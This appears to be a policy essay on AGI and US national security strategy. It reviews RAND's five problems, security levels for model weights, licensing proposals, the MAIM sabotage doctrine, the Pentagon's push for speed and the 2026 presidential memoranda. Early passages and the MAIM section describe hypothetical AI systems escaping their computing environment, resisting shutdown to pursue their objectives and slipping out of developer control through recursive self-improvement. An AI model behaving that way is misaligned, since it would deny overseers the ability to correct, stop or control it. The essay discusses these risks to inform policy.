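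AI systems might also become actors in their own right. Mitre imagines a machine, skilled at programming, that breaks out of its computer environment, operates across the internet and resists being switched off because that would interfere with its objectives. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes three ways to lose control. Someone might deliberately release a dangerous system. Automated AI research might advance faster than its safeguards. Or companies and armies might hand decisions to AI one by one, each for a sensible reason, until they depended on the machines too much to turn them off. Ordinary testing would probably miss the third, since every individual system might work as its users intended.

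The fifth problem is instability between states, which could arise even if AGI never does. Mitre warns that governments' beliefs about AGI may matter as much as the technology, because a state that expects a rival to gain a lasting advantage may attack first. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published expert essays on the subject in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

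Game theory helps explain why two states might enter a race that neither wants. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives a payoff *B* from adopting the technology later. AGI developed at the accelerated pace carries higher risks.

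As a simplified example with invented numbers, let *A* be 10 and *B* be 4. Suppose a country that accelerates alone is certain to be first, and otherwise each country has an even chance of being first, which is worth 7 on average. Suppose also that hastily built AGI harms both countries equally.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if hasty AGI costs each country 2 | Payoffs if it costs each country 4 |
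|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 7 each | 7 each |
| One accelerates alone | 8 for that country, 2 for the other | 6 for that country, 0 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

If the harm is 2, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 5 when they could have had 7. If the harm is 4, neither country gains by abandoning mutual restraint. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate, because that gives it 3 and restraint gives it 0. Abraham and colleagues also find that when the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. In their model, both governments have the same view of the risks. In practice they may disagree, and persuading a rival that the danger is real could be as important as any treaty.

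### Why RAND advises against solving one problem alone

Measures against one of these dangers can worsen another, as Mitre stressed in a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He gave two examples in an interview published by RAND. Some people want the government to build AGI through a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Mitre said this made sense for anyone concerned only with keeping America's lead, but it might provoke China into racing and so increase instability. Others want a moratorium until developers are certain they can control their systems. That would address the danger of a rogue AI, but China or another country might use the pause to move ahead and turn the technology into a weapon.

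Both examples depend on how China would respond. A moratorium that China joined and that both sides could verify would not have the drawback Mitre describes, and a crash programme would add little instability if China were already racing as fast as it could. His advice is best read as a demand that anyone proposing a strategy explain how it would affect all five problems.

Mitre's own recommendations are modest. It wants officials to understand the current technology, experiment with it on suitable computers and networks, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which RAND rehearses these contingencies. Participants face an acute crisis, and someone playing the president's national security adviser leads them through its implications. The page for RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics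 of AGI* reports hundreds of such simulations. They can expose gaps in a government's plans, but they provide little evidence of what is likely because their designers imagine the scenarios.

None of this requires anything of an AI developer. The demands on companies come from related work on theft, licensing and proof of safety.

### Security levels for model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the parameters it acquired in training, has the model and can remove its safeguards. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues addressed this danger in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. For each, they estimated how feasible it would be for attackers with different resources. They then defined five security levels, each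 matched to a stronger class of attacker:

- Security level 1 should stop amateurs who use simple, widely available methods.
- Security level 2 should stop professional hackers who look for easy targets.
- Security level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and a company's own disloyal employees.
- Security level 4 should stop the routine operations of the leading state hacking organisations.
- Security level 5 should stop those organisations' top-priority operations.

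Security levels 4 and 5 differ in how much a state wants the model. An intelligence service may assign a small team to a company that is one of its many targets. If the company has a model that could decide a war, the service might spend years recruiting an engineer or tampering with equipment before delivery. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes level 5 attackers as having expertise years ahead of publicly known methods.

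Developers do not publish enough detail for outsiders to rate their security with confidence, but it appears to be well short of level 5. Anthropic's 2025 policy for its more dangerous models covered attacks by criminal groups and corporate spies, but not by state programmes that specifically target the company, which suggests security close to level 3. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) called security at most AI companies "remarkably lax" and thought well-resourced states could obtain their information. The level 5 standard is still in its first revision, and in its 2024 report RAND did not expect companies to reach that level without government help.

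Protecting the weights would not be enough, because a rival that learned how a company trained its model could build its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the framework to this know-how, with 44 attack methods and another five levels. Know-how can be harder to protect than a file, because an employee might reveal it in a short conversation or a visitor might see it on a screen.

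Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that level 5 is worth pursuing. They think companies should be able to resist well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model for ideological reasons. But they say keeping out the most capable states could take years of extreme effort, and American companies could lose many of their best people, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of them. They think states should concentrate on chips instead, which are physical objects and easier to count than ideas. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence naming the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the buyer declared them. A chip could also estimate its own position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if someone had moved it to the wrong country.

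The right security level depends on the threat. Good protection against criminals would do much to reduce the danger from non-experts, but only level 5 would preserve a lead over China if China made theft a top priority. An adviser who wants the United States to build a decisive lead in AI but accepts level 3 security therefore takes a large risk that the United States will share that lead.

### Gladstone AI's action plan

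Gladstone AI proposed much stricter limits in *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, delivered to the State Department in February 2024. The department had commissioned the work in late 2022 for $250,000, as Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in March 2024. The company interviewed more than 200 people, including government officials, outside experts and employees of leading AI developers. It concluded that misuse or loss of control of advanced AI could destabilise global security much as nuclear weapons had. The plan carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views.

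Gladstone's main proposal was to regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them. Congress would create an AI agency and make it illegal to train a model with more computation than a ceiling set by the agency. Gladstone suggested, as an example, a ceiling just above the computation used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, the strongest models of the time. Above a lower threshold, developers would need the agency's permission to train and deploy new models. Gladstone also wanted the government to tighten export controls on chips, fund alignment research, and consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences.

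A computation threshold has a practical advantage because a regulator can estimate the computation before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Hendrycks and colleagues regard computing power as the main driver of AI progress and cite a correlation of more than 95% between training computation and scores on standard benchmarks. But a regulator cannot tell from a correlation across many models which of them are dangerous. Better training methods let a company get the same ability from less computation, so the threshold misses more dangerous models each year unless the regulator lowers it. The threshold could also catch a large model with no dangerous skills.

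The plan had little direct effect. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research centre, told *Time* that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the training ceiling. At the time, the Biden administration required developers only to report training runs above a much higher threshold, and President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025. Developers have since gone well past Gladstone's suggested ceiling.

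Gladstone's evidence was also better suited to raising the alarm than to justifying a ban. More than 200 interviews can show that people inside AI companies are worried, which matters because they see models before the public does. But it would take other kinds of evidence to establish how likely a catastrophe is, or that a model slightly above GPT-4 would be too dangerous to build.

Not all strategists who share Gladstone's fears favour licensing. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that good practice on safeguards can change each year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would require government tests of safeguards and make a developer presumptively liable for part of the damage when someone uses its systems to cause great harm, such as by making a weapon of mass destruction. Liability would give companies a reason to improve their safeguards without waiting for a regulator.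 It would do less about the worst cases, since a company that had helped to cause a pandemic could not pay for the damage.

### The national security case

Another proposal would require a developer to report incidents within 24 hours and to prepare a "national security case" arguing that its system is safe enough. The case would resemble the safety case that British engineers use, but the hazards it covers would include theft, misuse and loss of control. To make a convincing argument about theft, for example, a developer would have to name the attackers it expected, describe the barriers in their way and present the results of attempts to break in.

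This approach handles differences between models better than a computation threshold does. A small model trained on virology data would need a strong argument about biological weapons, even if it took little computation to train. But reviewers would need enough expertise to dispute the company's claims, and much of the best expertise is in the companies.

They would also have to decide what counts as safe enough. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk of losing control of AI near Compton's figure, but fear that officials in a race might accept a risk of more than 10%. AI developers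 have no theory comparable to the well-developed one the physicists used to calculate their risk, so a national security case could not honestly claim a figure like three in a million.

Hendrycks and colleagues think complete assurance for chips, computer systems and AI systems could be intractable, so they recommend several imperfect safeguards with different weaknesses. For a model, these might include training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and checking customers' identities. As with the independent checks on a targeting tool, the layers add little protection if a single error or clever prompt defeats them all.

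Reporting within 24 hours would help most after a theft or an escape, when a government might still be able to warn other companies or trace the stolen files. A company will seldom understand an incident within a day, so its first report would have to be short and provisional. The rule would also need to specify whether the 24 hours start when the incident occurs or when someone notices it, because a skilled thief may go undetected for months.

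### Deterrence through sabotage

The best-known strategy in this field, *Superintelligence Strategy*, relies on states to restrain each other. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data and AI services to developers and the military.

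The argument is that if one state builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, other states are at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect, and promises of peaceful intent will not reassure them.

Hendrycks and colleagues then describe one way a state might suddenly pull ahead, which they call an "intelligence recursion". In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research completely, and each generation designs the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate AI research, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They think an unrestrained recursion would probably lead to loss of control.

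The last premise is that AI projects are easy to damage. Training a frontier model requires large data centres that no country can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, states could escalate through five kinds of action:

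- They could spy on a developer's staff, devices and messages.
- They could covertly damage a training run, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
- They could openly attack data centres or their power supplies by cyber means.
- They could attack the same buildings physically.
- They could threaten targets unrelated to AI or begin wider hostilities.

Because these options already exist, Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default situation and argue that states should make it safer. They want governments to agree on what each step means, build large data centres far from cities and prevent rogue actors from acquiring many chips. They also want governments to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary consumer services, perhaps through inspections in which an AI system examines a facility and reports only whether it complies. Finally, they want governments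 not to fortify their largest AI projects. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this standoff to last for decades. They hope the threat of sabotage will give states a reason to accept inspections, and that inspections will eventually let them develop more capable AI without frightening each other.

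### Can states see a dangerous project?

Sabotage deters only if a state can tell when a rival is approaching the danger point. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold exists. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and in some fields long before others. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one state gains complete dominance or when its rivals know they must act.

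Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a threshold, since a huge fleet of AI systems engineering its successors without human help would clearly warrant disruption. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

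The comparison only partly answers Mazarr. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down. Fully automated research would take place inside a company's computers, where it might look much like human researchers using AI heavily, and human involvement could decline gradually. Inspectors could help, but a state would have less reason to admit them the more it had to hide.

Timing makes the problem worse. David Abecassis, another critic to whom Hendrycks and Khoja respond, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too short for rivals to react. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. Yet they also argue that one state could gain a decisive lead, because a developer might achieve overwhelming superiority shortly after handing research to machines. A recursion could be fast enough to leave rivals behind and still slow enough for them to detect and stop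 it, but the scheme works only if both are true.

### Is the threat credible?

Mazarr, who had criticised the scheme in an earlier essay with two RAND colleagues, argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because hackers could corrupt data or interfere with cooling instead. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so this sabotage could be mistaken for an accident. They point to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states could block the supply of advanced AI hardware for months or years.

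These replies make it credible that sabotage could delay a state, at least while companies' security remains poor. They give less reason to think it could permanently stop a determined state, particularly one that kept copies of its models and spread its work across many sites.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state from continuing its project. Giving up the project means losing it for certain, so the state might as well carry on and lose it only if the sabotage succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful, because rivals could tie their threats to especially dangerous methods and so encourage safer ones, and because the racing state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. This is a reasonable defence of a more limited scheme, which would slow and steer a race but might not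 prevent the decisive bid that MAIM was designed to stop.

### Would it cause the war it should prevent?

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would commit both sides to starting a conflict under ambiguous conditions. Each would study the other's AI programme for signs of danger, and a misreading could lead to an attack. Each would also have a reason to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence first might be able to block any strike. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. MAIM depends on striking first, whereas mutual assured destruction kept the peace by making a first strike pointless, since both sides could retaliate after being attacked.

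Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption and say that critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. They argue that the danger of misjudgement comes from the race, and that states would consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy. In their view, agreed steps and open communication would at least make those decisions more orderly. They compare the approach to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

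Abandoning MAIM would not remove the temptation to sabotage. But the doctrine also recommends that states expand their ability to attack AI projects and leave those projects exposed, and governments could decline to do either. The comparison with Iran is weaker than it looks, because China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

The scheme also relies heavily on signals that covert sabotage may not convey. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require a victim to know who attacked it, since the general risk of sabotage can deter. They also say that early attacks can signal that a state has crossed a line. But a developer whose training run fails may blame a software fault or the wrong country. To send a clear message, the attacker would have to reveal itself and accept a greater risk of retaliation.

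Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of *AI Frontiers*, which published the reply to critics and is funded by the Center for AI Safety. His critics at RAND also have ties to people who worry about AI risk. According to Abraham and colleagues, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is among the funders of RAND's work on AGI. Both sides of the dispute therefore come largely from a group of researchers and donors who already take AGI seriously.

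### RAND's proposals in 2026

RAND researchers have since moved towards strategies that would limit the damage whatever course AI takes. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare society to withstand attacks and accidents. These preparations would include stronger cyber security, better protection for infrastructure, disaster recovery, and work on alignment and control. He acknowledges that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

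Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They do not aim to win the AI race or to slow it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience and risk management as core parts of national competition in AI. This framing may appeal to officials who would reject a strategy presented as caution.

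These strategies suit dangers that accumulate gradually. They would be less useful if one country could quickly gain weapons that others could not prepare for, which is the case that most concerns Hendrycks and colleagues. Resilience is also expensive, and much of the infrastructure that needs protection belongs to private companies and local authorities.

RAND's newer modelling partly supports both sides. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome if the United States and China play a single round, even though cooperation would produce more economic growth. That is consistent with the claim that sabotage is the default. But adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes his model less stable, as Mazarr would expect. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes the cumulative dangers that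 both countries share, such as misuse and misalignment.

After drawing up the five problems with Mitre, Predd returned to the subject with Baker and colleagues (2026) in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that humanity needs both a way of living with AI that leaves people meaningful agency and enough stability between competing powers to build it. They treat loss of control and international instability as the central problems, and progress on each as a condition for progress on the other.

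The sharpest practical disagreement is over fortification. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that no enemy could expect a first strike to succeed. If a rival refused demands for transparency and negotiation and then hardened its project, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat the hardening as confirmation of hostile intent. An American company that followed Mazarr's advice could therefore give China evidence that would justify an attack under MAIM.

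## The case for speed

While the strategists who propose sabotage or resilience want to make competition over AI less dangerous, the Pentagon's current leaders want to win it. They think a slow American military is a bigger danger than a flawed AI system. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Secretary Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". In April he told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead" (Washington Examiner, *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, 2026).

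The military argument for speed is that commanders who find and strike targets faster can act before the enemy does, and AI speeds up both tasks. In May, Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress that two of the office's systems had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). One was the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources for commanders. He reported that the time needed to coordinate targeting had fallen from weeks to hours, and said the question was no longer whether such warfare worked but how to extend it across the department. However, he gave no rate of mistaken strikes, which a test engineer would want before agreeing that it worked.

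Stanley's figures do not show that China is outspending the United States on AI. He cited estimates that the Chinese state had invested $150 billion to $300 billion in energy and computing for AI in recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. But he also told Congress that American companies had spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. China may still direct its money better.

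Some advocates of speed add that a lead would make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it to get safety right, whereas a country in a close race could not risk pausing. If he is right, people who worry about losing control of AI should want the United States to move quickly now.

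### From "justified confidence" to "speed wins"

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence argued for competition in 2021 without treating safety as an obstacle. In its final report, it wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade. It wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025 and proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion. It also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it did not expect rivals to obey one.

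The same commissioners devoted a chapter to "justified confidence", meaning trust based on evidence of how a system performs. They wanted more testing, better standards and continued monitoring after deployment. Like today's test engineers, they expected distrust to slow adoption, because commanders would not use AI that behaved unpredictably and Congress would not fund it.

Some serving officers still argue this way. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that he could imagine AI choosing targets. But he said people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

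The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further in November 2024. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commissioners defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. They mainly proposed long-term contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies, and priority for AI in the system that decides whose defence orders suppliers fill first, rather than the secret government laboratory the name suggests. The proposal came without a plan for keeping such an AI system under control. In the 2026 defence act, Congress instead created a steering committee to prepare for AGI.

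In his January strategy, which concerned existing AI, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with delays in contracting and in authorising software for military networks. A monthly Barrier Removal Board gained the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth called such barriers operational risks and said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

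The board cannot waive the assessments that Congress required in the 2026 defence act. But MIL-STD-882E, the system-safety standard, is not a statute, so the board could probably excuse a programme from it. The 30-day target also leaves little time for long trials. If evaluators need ten weeks to test a model for use in a headquarters and begin on the day of its release, they will miss the target by about six weeks. Developers could ease this conflict by letting the Pentagon start testing their models before release.

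In the strategy's best-known sentence, Hegseth asks officials to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He offered no estimate of either risk, and which is greater must depend on the system. If a model drafts supply orders that a clerk checks, a delay of several months may well do more harm than the model's errors. If a model directs a swarm of armed drones, one error could kill many people, and whether to accept that risk depends on how urgently troops need the drones. "Imperfect" is also too broad, since no AI system is perfectly aligned. A useful rule would state how much misbehaviour a commander may accept for each kind of task.

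Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that Hegseth measures success by how fast the forces adopt AI and ignores reliability. That is slightly unfair, because he also asked for measures of "mission impact". But officials have mostly publicised figures on use. Stanley reported in September that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models, compared with perhaps 80,000 using AI in the department before its launch. Many users may find the platform helpful, but user counts are little evidence of how often it misleads them.

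The Navy has adopted the same position on alignment in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. It wants language models and AI agents to run on warships even when an enemy has cut communications. That is a good reason to install AI on the ship itself, but experts ashore could not help a crew whose model began to behave strangely while communications were down.

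### Memorandum 11 and its deadlines

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies in June. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered agencies to make frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

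Yet Trump also asked for more assurance than Hegseth had in January. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A robust system keeps performing in varied circumstances, including those outside its intended use. Steerability, which is close to alignment, is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. Trump told agencies to prioritise research on all four qualities but set no minimum level for any of them. A supplier could also argue that it had designed a model to be steerable even if the model often ignored instructions.

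He gave officials either 90 or 120 days for most of the work. The main tasks were:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| September 3, 2026 | Update the directive on autonomous weapons |
| September 3, 2026 | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems |
| September 3, 2026 | Plan access to advanced computing, including a test range for AI |
| October 3, 2026 | Change procurement so that agencies can quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers |
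| October 3, 2026 | Form partnerships with AI companies to protect their technology |
| October 3, 2026 | Draw up a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance |
| October 3, 2026 | Submit standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation |

The standard test methods could matter most for safety, because without them each agency can decide what counts as a pass. But officials were to send the methods to the White House for review and publish them only "where appropriate", and a further annex is classified. Outsiders may never learn whether agencies met some of these deadlines, or how demanding the tests are.

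Trump also ordered work to begin on a reserve of AI experts from outside government to help agencies. It could give the government another group of defence advisers, some of whom would understand frontier models better than most officials do. Many would presumably come from the companies whose products the government buys.

EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, dismisses the memorandum's passages on constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Those passages do make commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, but Trump added the usual clause that nobody can enforce the memorandum in court.

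### New names and new rules

On September 29, Trump issued *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which orders federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, websites and correspondence. For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts, and private parties have no new duties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safeguards the same day.

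The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. Its existing programmes and partnerships continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Marine Corps had already told its personnel that the new term does not change the rules on security, acquisition or responsible use, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports.

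The new name still has some practical effects. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical machines, but the government now uses almost the same word for any AI, including a program that sorts invoices, so a reader who sees that the Pentagon has fielded "super intelligence" could easily misunderstand what it has. The office has also redesigned its website, which now lists only Stanley and his deputy as leaders. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme. This matters more than the name if commanders and members of Congress cannot find out who is responsible for a targeting system.

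The order could also lead to a change in the law, which only Congress can make. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and any related amendments to statutes. Depending on its breadth, the definition could remove some systems from laws that now apply to AI or bring more systems under them.

Other changes in 2026 affected what officials and soldiers may do. The January strategy created a board that can waive rules, and Memorandum 11 told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The new text describes systems in which AI can initiate an action while a person monitors it, whereas under the earlier approach a person initiated the action.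 It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human checks. Doctrine guides commanders and does not replace the weapons directive, but this revision probably matters more to an officer choosing targets than anything in the September order.

### "Unilateral disarmament"

Stanley defended the policy again on September 23, a few hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due to arrive in the United States. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported him. Stanley acknowledged that AI carries risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reported.

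The phrase fairly describes some proposals. If American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese companies did not, China would catch up. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development in the United States until safeguards were in place, and China could ignore it. But Sanders has also urged Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause, which would not be unilateral. "Disarmament" is also misleading, because the armed forces would keep the AI they already had.

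Stanley's objection would be more persuasive if the administration were seeking an agreement that bound both countries, because officials who rule out such agreements can describe almost any restraint as unilateral. On the same day, Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*.

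### How much testing a lead can buy

Suppose an American developer has a model *L* months before any Chinese developer can match it. It can hold the model back for extra testing for at most *L* months without losing its lead. If the American government wants to remain at least *m* months ahead, the developer has at most *L* − *m* months for that testing. If officials want to keep the whole lead for military advantage, the developer has no time for extra tests.

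Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models from any country by about three months on average.

| Assumed lead | Most extra testing if the United States lets rivals draw level | Most extra testing if it wants to stay three months ahead |
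|---|---|---|
| 7 months (average Chinese lag) | 7 months | 4 months |
| 4 months (smallest Chinese lag) | 4 months | 1 month |
| 3 months (average open-weight lag) | 3 months | None |
| None (a rival has stolen the weights) | None | None |

A developer also loses part of its lead each time it stops other work to test a new model. Suppose it starts seven months ahead of a rival country and each test takes four months. If both countries otherwise progress at the same rate, it will be three months ahead after the first test and a month behind after the second. It could avoid the loss by training the next model while it tests the current one, but it might then build on a system whose faults it has not yet found.

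Epoch measures both lags with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. It compares the date a leading model reached a given score with the date a follower matched it. The index is a reasonable guide to the general ability of released models, but a poor guide to who has better military AI. It may understate the American lead, because companies keep some of their best models private. Anthropic, for example, did not plan a public release of Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. The index may also overstate how close the followers are, because developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them as useful in other work.

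Theft would leave the United States some advantages, because China would still need enough chips to run a stolen model widely and enough skill to improve it. But an undetected theft could be worse than a lead known to be small, because American officials might approve months of extra testing, believing they were still ahead. Rivals can also learn from a stronger model without copying its weights, by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Kratsios alleged in an April memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to the Washington Examiner. If so, each public release helps rivals catch up.

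The example concerns companies that develop frontier models, but most of the Pentagon's hurry is about fielding them. If the Pentagon spends two extra months testing a model that a company has already released, American AI research does not slow down, but American forces use an older model for two more months. How much that matters depends on what China's forces have in the field. The United States could lead in language models and still lag in weapons. The Washington Examiner cites a report that a Chinese parade of autonomous drones had convinced the Pentagon that it was behind in that area.

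A lead makes AI safer only if someone uses it for safety work. Hegseth reserved no part of the American lead for testing and told officials to put new models into use within 30 days. Hastings-Woodhouse describes what a government running a single AGI project would need in order to be able to stop. The government would set risk thresholds in advance and require evidence of safety before each new stage. A board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, could refuse permission to train the next model. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause themselves. She takes no position on whether such a project is wise, but her proposals make Aschenbrenner's idea more credible because they would give particular people the authority to use the time a lead provides.

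### Does a race for superintelligence defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman grant that superintelligence would give its developer a decisive military advantage, but they think this assumption, which motivates the race to build it, is also the best argument against racing. A rival that believed it would have good reason to attack before the developer finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a major state might also be powerful enough to escape its developers, and racing would have left them less time to learn how to control it. If they did keep control, a few people would hold power that courts and voters might be unable to check. Even if the United States won the race, it could therefore lose the security and democracy it had raced to protect.

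Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. The same dilemma arises in Abraham and colleagues' model when hastily built AGI is harmful enough. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States should work on agreements that each side can verify.

The best reply is that the United States cannot yet verify what China is doing. Developers can improve their training methods without building anything that a satellite could see, and a government with a secret project would have a strong reason to sign a pause. If China is going to race anyway, American restraint makes China more likely to be first without preventing the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe. Advocates of speed can add that an American lead would help in negotiations, since China has less reason to accept limits if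 it expects to win.

This reply justifies continued investment as long as agreements cannot be verified, but it gives less support to a crash programme for AGI, which could provoke the Chinese race that Mitre warned of. It would also be odd to treat verification as impossible while spending little on developing it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that even a government racing towards AGI should fund a team to develop verification technology, such as controls built into AI chips.

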